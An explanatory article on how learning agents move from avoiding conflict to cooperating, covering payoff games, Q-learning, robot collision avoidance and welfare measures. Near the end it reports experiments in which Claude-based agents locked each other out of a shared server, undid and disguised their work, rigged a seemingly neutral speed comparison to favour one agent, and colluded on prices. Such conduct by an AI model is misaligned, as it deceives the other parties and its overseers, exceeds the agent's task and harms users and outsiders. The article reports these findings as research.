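# How learning agents come to cooperate rather than merely avoid conflict

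## Joint gains and three kinds of agent

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how programs, called agents, learn to act while others act, and often learn, in the same environment. An agent may be a robot in a warehouse, a bidding program in an auction, a character in a simulated world or a language model that negotiates for its user. Because each agent's results depend on what the others do, the field takes much of its vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of such situations.

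Two warehouse robots may never collide and still leave a crate on the floor because neither can lift it alone. Counting collisions would not reveal this failure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) covers both collisions and missed chances to work together by describing a cooperative opportunity as a situation in which agents may be able to achieve joint gains or avoid joint losses. A joint gain leaves every agent better off than a stated baseline. In a non-conflicting outcome, the agents do not obstruct or damage each other, whether or not a joint gain was available. The robots that leave the crate reach a non-conflicting outcome but miss a joint gain.

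### Payoffs, equilibria and learning

The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both start with 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

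| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark for language-model agents, used exactly these numbers.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed. "Always defect" is a policy, and so is "cooperate unless the other player defected last time". A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response is to defect whatever the other player does, since defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. When every agent is playing a best response to the others, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and the set of policies is called a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is the only Nash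 equilibrium in the single-round game.

A Pareto improvement makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement because both payoffs rise from 1 to 2. Moving from mutual defection to one-sided cooperation is not, because the cooperator's payoff drops to 0 even though the total rises from 2 to 3. A joint gain is a Pareto improvement that makes every agent better off. Tewolde and colleagues also use this strict case, and test a mechanism meant to produce cooperation by asking whether rational players can use it to reach an outcome that all of them prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

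Equilibrium is a description of where play could come to rest. How agents get there is a question about learning, and most of the work in this field uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever has paid well. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the standard formal model. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step the agent corrects the estimate:

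Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a learner plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with someone who always cooperates. The learner ignores the future (γ = 0), uses α = 0.5 and starts with its estimates for cooperating and defecting both at zero. Cooperating once raises the first estimate to 1, and defecting once raises the second to 1.5. With more attempts the estimates approach 2 and 3, so the learner settles on defection.

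Q-learning provably finds the best policy for a single agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, under certain conditions on the learning rate α. The proof does not carry over to several learners, because each learner changes the others' environment as it improves. The model for several learners is the Markov game, in which each agent has its own reward and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. An independent learner is an agent that improves its own payoff in such a game and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

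Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, describe a Markov game with two states. Two agents play a public goods game, where both do better if both contribute, but each is tempted to hold back. In the prosperous state, every agent that holds back adds 0.1 to the chance of a collapse. In the degraded state, each agent receives a penalty of 5 per step, and the chance of recovery is 1 in 100. When they modelled learners playing this game, discount factors below 0.7 always led to full defection and those above 0.85 always led to full cooperation. In between, the result depended on the learners' initial strategies. An agent that gives enough weight to the future has a selfish reason to prevent the collapse, so cooperation here does not depend on reciprocity.

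### Common interest, dilemmas and rival agreements

The difficulty of cooperation depends first on how far the agents' interests agree. Dafoe and colleagues place games on a line from pure common interest, where whatever raises one agent's payoff raises everyone's, through mixed motives to pure conflict. Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, and such games are rare. If games are distinguished only by how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two actions each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

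In a common-interest game, no agent is tempted to cheat, but agents can still fail to coordinate. For example, two players who each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two options, and 0 otherwise, may choose different options.

A social dilemma adds temptation, because each agent gains by defecting even though all would be better off if all cooperated. For two players with two actions, Du and colleagues state the conditions in terms of four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. 2R > T + S means that steady cooperation is better than taking turns exploiting each other. T > R is called greed and P > S is called fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma above has both, with 3 > 2 and 1 > 0, while the stag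 hunt has only fear. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or hares separately. Each would prefer to hunt the stag if sure the other would join, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets less than a hare.

Other games have several cooperative outcomes, and the agents disagree about which to choose. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls these bargaining problems and illustrates them with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Bach gives them 3 and 2, Stravinsky gives them 2 and 3, and going separately gives both nothing. An obvious solution is to toss a coin that both can see. In a lopsided version, Bach gives 4 and 1, and Stravinsky gives 2 and 2. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach (5 against 4), while maximizing the worse-off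 player's payoff favors Stravinsky (2 against 1). Maximizing the product of the two payoffs, another standard criterion, favors the coin toss, which yields 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5 instead of 4 for either concert. All three criteria are reasonable, but if two developers train their agents on different ones, both agents may hold out for their own solution and get nothing, even though neither tried to take advantage of the other.

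### Avoiding, restrained and adaptive agents

An avoiding agent treats others as obstacles and avoids interfering with them. A restrained agent gives up some payoff for others' sake because of a fixed rule or preference, whatever they do in return. An adaptive agent's behaviour depends on what the others do or on how they learn. These are working labels for organising the evidence, not an established taxonomy, and one system can fit more than one of them. For example, a delivery robot might keep its distance from strangers and trade favours with robots in its own fleet.

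The distinction between restrained and adaptive agents has a counterpart in the literature. Du and colleagues contrast altruistic rewards, which encourage an agent to help regardless of how others behave, with reciprocal methods, which make its help depend on their behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) presented an early reciprocal system in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents start by cooperating, respond when a partner exploits them, and later try to return to mutual cooperation.

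In a small game invented to illustrate the differences, each of two agents can Grab what lies in a common area, stay Apart on its own patch, or Join the other in a task that requires both.

| | Grab | Apart | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grab** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 6, 0 |
| **Apart** | 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Join** | 0, 6 | 1, 2 | 5, 5 |

To find the equilibria, take the other agent's three options in turn. If it grabs, the best response is to stay apart, for 2 instead of 0. If it stays apart, the best response is to grab, for 3 instead of 2 or 1. If it joins, the best response is again to grab, for 6 instead of 5 or 2. Only two pairs of actions are best responses to each other, Grab/Apart and its mirror image Apart/Grab. These are the two pure equilibria, pure meaning that neither agent randomises. (There is a third equilibrium in which both randomise, grabbing a third of the time and otherwise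 staying apart. It is worth 2 to each, and they clash in one round out of nine.)

Both pure equilibria are free of conflict. The agent on its own patch gets 2 whatever the other does, so the grabber, which gets 3, takes nothing away from it. If both joined, each would get 5, and their total would be 10 instead of 5. Joining is therefore a joint gain over either equilibrium.

Joining is unstable because an agent that switches from Join to Grab gets 6 instead of 5. Its partner is left with 0, and the partner's best move is then to withdraw. This leads to Grab/Apart, where the agent that switched gets 3. Without the Grab option, the game would be a stag hunt, and joining would be a best response to joining.

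Against a self-interested learner, an avoiding agent that always stays apart gets 2. The learner discovers that grabbing yields 3 and keeps doing it. This result is safe for the avoiding agent but rules out a joint gain, because no partner can join with an agent that always stays apart. A restrained agent that always joins would get 5 with a partner of its own kind, but against the learner it gets 0 while the learner gets 6. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that rational agents will exploit unconditional cooperation, and it calls an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other is uncooperative. Over many rounds, such conditional strategies can make joining worthwhile even for a selfish partner.

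The self-interested learner is also adaptive, because it changes its behaviour depending on its partner, but here it learns to grab rather than cooperate.

The game is a social dilemma in the broad sense, because each agent gains by abandoning an arrangement that would leave both better off. It does not meet two narrower definitions. *Translucent Players* (2014) requires a single Nash equilibrium, and this game has three. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) requires that cooperating raise the group's total whatever the others do, but when the other agent stays apart, joining gives a total of 3 and grabbing gives 5.

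### Welfare scores and single matches

Payoffs from different games are not comparable as they stand. Tewolde and colleagues therefore rescale them so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. Applied to the average over all players, this gives normalised welfare:

normalised welfare = (average payoff − payoff when all defect) / (payoff when all cooperate − payoff when all defect)

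For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that is the average payoff minus 1. A pair with one cooperator and one defector averages 1.5 and scores 0.5. A population in which half the pairs cooperate fully and the other half defect fully also scores 0.5, although nobody in it is being exploited. Single agents' payoffs, rescaled in the same way, can fall outside the range. In the mixed pair, the cooperator scores −1 and the defector scores 2. Across four social dilemmas with nothing added to encourage cooperation, the six language models in *CoopEval* averaged 0.072. GPT-4o, the oldest of them, fell below the range at −0.132. It still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the others nearly always defected.

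Normalised welfare in the three-action game also depends on which outcome counts as defection. The two pure equilibria score 0.5 if Grab/Grab is the zero point and about 0.17 if Apart/Apart is. On either scale, Grab/Join scores higher than the equilibria (0.6 on the first), although the agent that joined gets nothing. Normalised welfare can therefore rise while one agent loses out, so establishing a joint gain requires checking each agent's payoff.

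Actions are no easier to interpret than scores. The next table shows the behaviour that four policies settle into against three partners that never change what they do, with the agent's own payoff listed first.

| Policy | Partner always joins | Partner always grabs | Partner always stays apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay apart | Apart (2, 1) | Apart (2, 3) | Apart (2, 2) |
| Always join | Join (5, 5) | Join (0, 6) | Join (1, 2) |
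| Join if the partner joined last time, otherwise stay apart | Join (5, 5) | Apart (2, 3) | Apart (2, 2) |
| Learn the best response | Grab (6, 0) | Apart (2, 3) | Grab (3, 2) |

Three of the four policies behave the same way against the grabber and earn the same payoff, so an observer who sees only that match can't tell them apart. The avoiding agent would have stayed apart anyway, the conditional joiner has given up on this partner, and the learner has found nothing better. A match between two agents that keep joining is just as ambiguous, since the restrained agent and the conditional one behave alike until somebody grabs. Observing each policy with different partners reveals the differences. In this table, the joiner and the grabber are enough, but only because there are so few candidate policies.

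Tewolde and colleagues argue that in games that are not pure conflict, one can measure how good an agent is only relative to a population of other agents. They therefore played every model against every other. Tests with unfamiliar partners go further and check whether cooperation learned with one set of partners survives with another.

### What counts as cooperation

Du and colleagues describe cooperating in a social dilemma as playing strategies "for the good of all players", and defecting as playing selfish strategies that are often individually rational. They also use "cooperation" for teams whose members share a single reward, where nobody is tempted to defect. Barfuss and colleagues define cooperation as a group's ability to act together, successfully and voluntarily, toward a common interest, even when short-term or individual gains make selfish behaviour more appealing.

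Du and colleagues treat cooperation as a property of an agent's strategy, so an agent can cooperate by itself, and the agent that keeps joining while its partner grabs is doing so. For Barfuss and colleagues, cooperation is something a group achieves or fails to achieve, and that pair fails because the two are not acting together and nothing has succeeded. The group definition is closer to the idea of a joint gain, although "voluntarily" is hard to pin down. Barfuss and colleagues list taxes and subsidies from an outside authority among the established ways of sustaining cooperation, so the word can hardly exclude incentives imposed from above.

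The two papers agree more closely on measurement. Barfuss and colleagues explain that in the simple models of complex systems science, "cooperate" is a predefined action, and more of it means more welfare. Reinforcement learners usually have no such action. They have to discover what cooperative behaviour consists of, and researchers judge the result by total welfare. Du and colleagues likewise found that work on mixed-motive games relies on the sum of all agents' rewards. They saw little consensus on how else to measure cooperativeness. Many of the other measures, such as the amount of waste that agents clear from a simulated river, apply to only one task. A few are more general, including the Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally rewards are distributed and would immediately show that a pair like Grab/Join is unequal.

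Even the stricter test, that every agent must gain, depends on the baseline. Staying apart is a joint gain over Grab/Grab, because each agent gets 2 instead of nothing, but not over Grab/Apart, because the grabber loses a point and the other agent gains none. Two vehicles on a collision course both gain by missing each other, and in the terms of Dafoe and colleagues they have avoided a joint loss. But a record free of collisions does not show whether they could also have done something worthwhile together.

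## Agents that avoid collisions

### Velocity obstacles and reciprocal avoidance

Two robots drive towards each other across a warehouse floor. Each can measure the other's position, size and velocity, but not its destination. Each robot can calculate which of its possible velocities would lead to a crash and choose from the rest. Roboticists call the set of dangerous velocities a velocity obstacle.

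Suppose that robots A and B are discs with a radius of 0.3 m, that their centres are 4 m apart, and that each drives straight at the other at 1 m/s. They touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. The geometry is simplest if B is imagined as standing still, so that A approaches it at the relative velocity v = v_A − v_B, here 2 m/s. One can then shrink A to a point and enlarge B to a radius of 0.6 m, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If v points anywhere into the enlarged disc, the robots will collide. The directions that do so form a cone around the line from A to B, and its half-angle θ is given by

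sin θ = (r_A + r_B) / d

where r_A and r_B are the radii and d is the distance between the centres. In the example, sin θ is 0.15 and θ is about 8.6°. Planners usually look only a few seconds ahead, so they cut off the tip of the cone, which holds velocities too slow to cause a crash in that time. Adding B's velocity to every velocity in the cone gives the velocities that A itself must not choose.

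A robot that treats B as an ordinary moving obstacle picks the safe velocity closest to its preferred velocity, which usually points straight at its goal. This works if B keeps its course. If B runs the same program, each robot swerves far enough to avoid the collision by itself. Both then find their direct routes clear, turn back, and are on course to collide again. They can sway from side to side like two people who meet in a corridor.

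Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a method by Van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, divides the work. Let u be the smallest change that would take the relative velocity out of the cone. In the example, u has a size of 2 × sin θ = 0.3 m/s and is almost entirely sideways. A changes its velocity by half of u, and B changes its own by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each robot thus contributes 0.15 m/s, and the relative velocity changes by the full 0.3. (In an exactly head-on approach both edges of the cone are equally close, so the robots also need a common way to break the tie, such as veering to the right.)

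A robot with many neighbours repeats the calculation for each one. Each time, it draws a line in a diagram of its possible velocities, through the point v_A + u/2 and at right angles to u, and rules out every velocity on the side containing v_A. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. It can do this many times a second without exchanging messages. In a dense crowd, the lines may rule out every velocity. ORCA then picks the velocity that violates the constraints least, and can no longer guarantee safety.

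The method assumes reciprocity: every robot follows the same rule. If A makes its half of the correction and B drives straight on, their centres are on course to pass about 0.3 m apart, half the distance they need. A will detect this at its next update and correct further, but it ends up making B's share of the correction as well.

### Learned avoidance

ORCA reacts to the robots' current motion without predicting how the encounter will develop. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) shows one ORCA agent forcing another to take a wide arc to its goal. The paper introduces CADRL, an early attempt to learn avoidance. Its core is a neural network that estimates how soon an agent will reach its goal, given the positions and velocities of that agent and one neighbour. To choose a move, the agent predicts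 where each of 35 velocities would put it one second later if its neighbour kept moving as before, and picks the velocity with the best estimated result. With several neighbours, it rates each velocity by the worst of the estimates for the individual neighbours.

Chen and colleagues first trained the network on 500 paths generated by ORCA. They then had two agents, both using the network, practise against each other, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding or coming within 0.2 m. To compare the network with ORCA, they measured extra time on 100 random layouts for each group size. Extra time is how many seconds longer an agent took than it would have needed to go straight to its goal at its preferred speed.

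| Agents | ORCA, average | CADRL, average | ORCA, 75th percentile | CADRL, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1.33 | 0.70 |

CADRL's reported improvement of more than 26% over ORCA applies to the harder layouts. On the median layout, the two methods performed about equally. CADRL agents kept further apart than ORCA agents in every group size except six, where the distances were almost the same, so the time savings did not generally come from passing closer to other agents.

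Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the value that the network learned for an agent's behaviour when that agent reached its goal with less than 1 second of extra time while the other needed more than 2. Without this penalty, agents often drove straight at their goals and left the other to yield. Rewarding each agent for its own speed and safety was not enough to make them share the work of avoiding collisions, so the designers had to make the other agent's delay count too.

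### The freezing robot

People in a crowd do not run ORCA, so a cautious planner predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids all the predicted positions. In a dense crowd it often finds none, and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), Trautman explained its causes further and tested a remedy with real people.

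Uncertainty is an obvious possible cause, because errors accumulate the further ahead a planner looks. In the simplest case, each time step adds an independent error with standard deviation σ to the predicted position, so the total error after k steps has standard deviation σ√k. If σ is 0.2 m, the total reaches 1 m after 25 steps. By then, the areas where a few people might be cover a whole corridor. Much of the earlier research therefore tried to predict individuals better, or limited how far the uncertainty could grow.

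Trautman argued that even perfect prediction of each person would not solve the problem. For example, three people might be walking side by side down a corridor 3 m wide. Each is 0.5 m across, with gaps of 0.5 m between them and 0.25 m next to the walls. A robot 0.6 m wide comes the other way. If the planner has perfect predictions of their paths and treats those paths as fixed, it correctly finds no way through. But if two neighbours each moved 10 cm away from the other, the gap would be 0.7 m and the robot would fit. People often make room for one another like this. The planner misses the option because it treats people's paths as independent of what the robot does.

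Joint planning removes this assumption. Trautman's model starts with a Gaussian process for each person and for the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, here the paths someone might take, and its parameters come from recordings of people walking. The model then gives less weight to combinations of paths in which two come too close, so in the likely combinations the paths bend around each other. The robot follows its own path from one of these combinations, so a single calculation both predicts the crowd's movement and plans the robot's route. In the corridor, a combination in which two people step slightly aside is quite likely, so the robot can plan to go between them.

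Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology during busy hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the joint planner performed about as well as people who steered the robot by remote control. A planner that predicted people's movements without modelling cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler reactive planner was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

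A robot that expects people to make room could be dangerous if they don't, because it heads for gaps that haven't opened yet. In the cafeteria, the planner that expected cooperation was also the safer one, but this was only one setting, where people could see the robot and were used to weaving around each other. Getting the robot through also doesn't automatically produce a joint gain. The two people in the corridor give up a little space and get nothing in return, unless the robot would otherwise stop in the middle and block everyone.

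### Traffic laws

If everybody keeps to the right, nobody has to predict who will swerve which way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied rules of this sort, which designers set in advance and every programmer agrees to obey. A social law, as they define it, restricts what agents may do in given situations. It is a compromise between having one programmer dictate every robot's movements and letting the robots negotiate each time they meet. (Agents can also learn conventions for themselves.)

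Shoham and Tennenholtz's main example is a square grid on which robots receive destinations at random times. Two robots collide if they are on the same point. The first law they consider is for robots that cannot sense each other. It requires all robots to keep moving along one fixed route that snakes through every point of the grid and returns to its start. Since they all move at the same speed in the same direction, they cannot collide. But a robot may have to travel almost the entire route to reach the point next to it, which takes nearly 10,000 steps on a 100 × 100 grid.

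The second law is for robots that can see the neighbouring points. It lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original one, alternating in direction, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. Special rules govern the blocks between the streets. A robot must enter a block at a set corner, wait for a set period, and follow a prescribed pattern to its destination and out again. If the number of robots is at most on the order of √n, a trip that would take t time units on an empty grid takes about

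t + 2n

time units, plus a term that becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip of length n therefore takes roughly three times as long as it would without traffic. The energy cost of a long trip hardly rises at all, because a waiting robot can switch itself off. For larger numbers of robots, still fewer than n, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a third scheme, in which robots circulate through the grid and reach any single destination within 4n time units.

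In general, a stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz treat a law as useful if every agent can still get from any important state to any other, whatever the others do within the law. Finding such a law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it efficiently for all large cases.

The guarantees also require every robot to follow the rules. Keeping right is mostly self-enforcing, because a robot that drives on the left among robots that drive on the right will crash. But a robot that skipped the waiting period inside the blocks might arrive sooner while putting the others at risk, and the analysis assumes that no programmer will write such a robot.

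The traffic laws keep robots from interfering with each other, but they do not get two robots to lift a crate together, even though Shoham and Tennenholtz list joint lifting as one reason robots need one another. They do suggest laws that would help with shared work, such as requiring robots to return public tools to their places and to tell others where a tool is. Each robot would do a little extra work for the others and benefit when they did the same. A law can therefore produce joint gains if its designer has thought of them.

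### Who gives way

When agents learn to avoid each other without a law, they may settle on an arrangement that favours one of them. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross to opposite sides of a 64 × 64 grid. Each agent received a reward for arriving, a small penalty for every time step and a large penalty for a collision. In one version the agents started face to face, and in the other their paths crossed at right angles. Both agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network.

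The agents learned different behaviour even though their starting positions were symmetric. One went straight to its target every time. The other stepped aside when they met head-on and waited when their paths crossed. The agent that happened to find the reward first got the better role. It started to shorten its route, and the other learned to work around it.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain the result with a payoff table. Let s be the payoff for an unobstructed straight run, a the payoff for a run with a detour, and d the payoff for a crash, with s > a > d.

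| | Other goes straight | Other avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | d, d | s, a |
| **Avoid** | a, s | a, a |

An agent's best response is to avoid if the other goes straight, because a detour is better than a crash, and to go straight if the other avoids. The pure equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which one agent avoids and the other goes straight. Biologists know this pattern from the hawk-dove game, a model of animal conflict in which an aggressive strategy does well against a peaceful one but badly against itself.

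The unequal outcome in this table wastes none of the available payoff. Compared with both agents avoiding, it gives the hawk more and the dove the same, so it is a Pareto improvement, though not a joint gain. The problem is how the benefit is divided. If the agents took turns going straight, each would average (s + a)/2 and the total would stay the same. But a learner that has found the straight route has no reason to take turns, and its partner can't make it do so without risking a crash. The penalty in CADRL addresses the same tendency by making one-sided encounters less valuable to the agent that gains from them. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not say how many training runs they carried out, so their result shows that the split can arise but not how often it does.

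The speed of learning can also decide which equilibrium the agents reach. Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates*, simulated four particles that start on one side of a circle and head for the points directly opposite. A particle's cost J combines the fuel it uses, its distance from the destination and a penalty for coming close to the others. Each begins with the plan that would be best if it were alone, then repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction that lowers its own cost:

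u_i ← u_i − γ_i ∂J_i/∂u_i

Here u_i is particle i's plan, a list of the forces it will apply, and γ_i is its learning rate. Chasnov and colleagues found that changing which particle learned more slowly led the group to a different equilibrium, even with the same starting points, destinations and costs. A fast learner soon adapts to what a slow learner is doing, and the slow learner then makes small adjustments around that response, so it acts somewhat like a leader. An agent might therefore learn slowly on purpose to stay closer to its original plan. But slower learning by one agent can also make an equilibrium unstable, in which case the group may never settle there.

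Differences in speed can cost everyone something, too. In a simpler game from the same work, two players choose positions on a circle, and each wants to be near a favourite spot but far from the other player. If θ_i is a player's position, φ_i its favourite spot and α_i the strength of that preference, its cost is

−α_i cos(θ_i − φ_i) + cos(θ_i − θ_j)

With the values Chasnov and colleagues used, there are two stable equilibria. Substituting the positions into the formula gives the players costs of about −0.97 and −1.70 at one, and −0.32 and −1.29 at the other. Lower costs are better, so both players prefer the first. When the players learned at the same speed, two highlighted starting points led to the better equilibrium. When one player learned ten times as fast as the other, the same starting points could lead to the worse one. The players stopped getting in each other's way at either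 equilibrium, but at the worse one both could have done better.

### Language-model agents in a shared workspace

Programs built on large language models can also interfere with each other, for example by editing the same file. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes several experiments with groups of agents based on the company's Claude models. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and code repository.

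Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to change the common code. If two pull requests change the same lines in different ways, somebody has to reconcile them before both can be merged. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the agents merged and how much they shared code. An agent's sharing score for a file is the proportion of the file that others wrote. The overall score averages these, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger part. For example, an agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 lines in another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

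The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but merged little of their work. In groups of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980. Both left most unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a relatively large amount of shared code.

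The sharing score shows that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided conflicts by working in separate files, although the merge rate alone would suggest that they had learned to coordinate. This is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers also divide up large projects, and separate files are a sensible way to do it. The test is whether the parts combine into a better product, but every group's game was poor, with confusing controls and a steep learning curve. Instructions that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference. Sonnet 5's way of working looks more like cooperation, but the experiment gives no evidence that it led to a better game.

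In the second experiment, the task was easy to split up. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, discuss their work on a forum and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently. Anthropic measured effort in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.

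With Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million, and the communicating group found 266 using 27 million, or about 9.9 per million. But about half of the group's findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents were confined to. If only findings within those directories are counted, the group's rate falls to about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. Only 12 findings were common to both methods, so each found flaws that the other missed.

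The group's larger total therefore can't be credited to communication alone. Its members were free to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. They also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. Separating these effects would require a third set of agents with the same freedom to search but no forum. Mistakes were also less likely to disrupt other agents in this task than in the game project. Overlooking a flaw does not spoil anyone else's work, whereas a bad change to the game could hold up many others.

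In the third experiment, the agents could not all fulfill their instructions. Three copies of a model each had to translate the same Python program on a shared server into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. The agents quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They undid each other's work, locked each other out of the server and disguised what they were doing.

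Anthropic classified a run as ending in force if an agent won by locking the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all agreed to a resolution. Of the runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and came to terms with them. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or were unsettled when time ran out, and some of the others ended in passivity.

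Whether a truce is a joint gain depends on what it replaces. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 if its language is adopted and 0 if not, and fighting lowers every agent's payoff by c, where c is between 0 and 1.

| Ending | Agent whose language is adopted | Each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Endless fight | (none) | −c |
| Victory by force | 1 − c | −c |
| Everyone stands down early | (none) | 0 |
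| Agreed contest, no fighting | 1 | 0 |

Standing down is a joint gain over an endless fight, because every agent avoids losing c, but not over a victory by force, because the victor would drop from 1 − c to 0. An agreed contest leaves all three agents better off than a victory by force if the same agent wins both. If a different agent wins the contest, the one that would have won by force is worse off. A truce after a long fight helps less, because the agents have already lost much of c.

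These payoffs reflect only the agents' assigned goals, and the users may judge the outcomes differently. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which could help all three users if their instructions had clashed by mistake. Other agreements can leave outsiders worse off. In a pricing experiment, for example, Claude agents avoided a price war by colluding.

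Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's speed in each language and keep the fastest version. In one group, the agent responsible for Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

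## Agents that restrain themselves

A restrained agent gives something up without any agreement, unlike the two translation agents that lost their contest. Designers usually build such an agent by changing its reward to a mixture of its own payoff and the payoffs of others. The learning method can stay the same, since the agent still tries to maximize its reward.

### Caring about the other agent's payoff

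With two agents, the simplest mixture puts a weight w on the other's payoff and 1 − w on one's own:

u = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 1/2 cares only about the total. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives the other 2, so it raises u if

−(1 − w) + 2w > 0

which is true when w exceeds 1/3. If cooperation costs c and gives the other b, the threshold is c/(b + c). An agent that can give 9 at a cost of 1 needs a weight of only 1/10.

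With w = 0.4, the agent values the four outcomes as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 1.2 |
| **Defect** | 1.8 | 1 |

Cooperating is better by 0.2 in both columns, so the agent doesn't need to predict what the other will do, remember what it did last time or even recognise it. This is the main practical argument for restraint. Two such agents get 2 each from their first encounter, even if they are strangers who will never meet again, whereas conditional cooperation requires some information about how the partner has behaved.

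However, a selfish partner gets 3 and leaves the restrained agent with 0. More training does not help, because the agent is learning to maximise u. Its u is 1.2 when it is exploited and only 1 when it defects, so it has no reason to stop cooperating.

An agent with a fixed preference can still act differently depending on what the other agent does. In the game with the options Grab, Apart and Join, joining is the best response to a joiner once w exceeds 1/6, because 5 is then more than 6(1 − w). Against a grabber, joining is better than staying apart only if w exceeds 2/5. An agent with w = 0.2 would therefore join a joiner and stay apart from a grabber. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such middle range, because the effect of cooperating on each agent's payoff is the same whatever the other agent does. A designer who knows the payoffs can sometimes choose a weight that makes a joint gain stable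 without exposing the agent to much exploitation. But Grab/Apart remains an equilibrium at w = 0.2, so two such agents could still miss the joint gain.

### Guilt and envy

A weighted sum ignores how the agents divide the total. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike inequality, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for reinforcement learning. In the original model, a player i in a group of N has the utility

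U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

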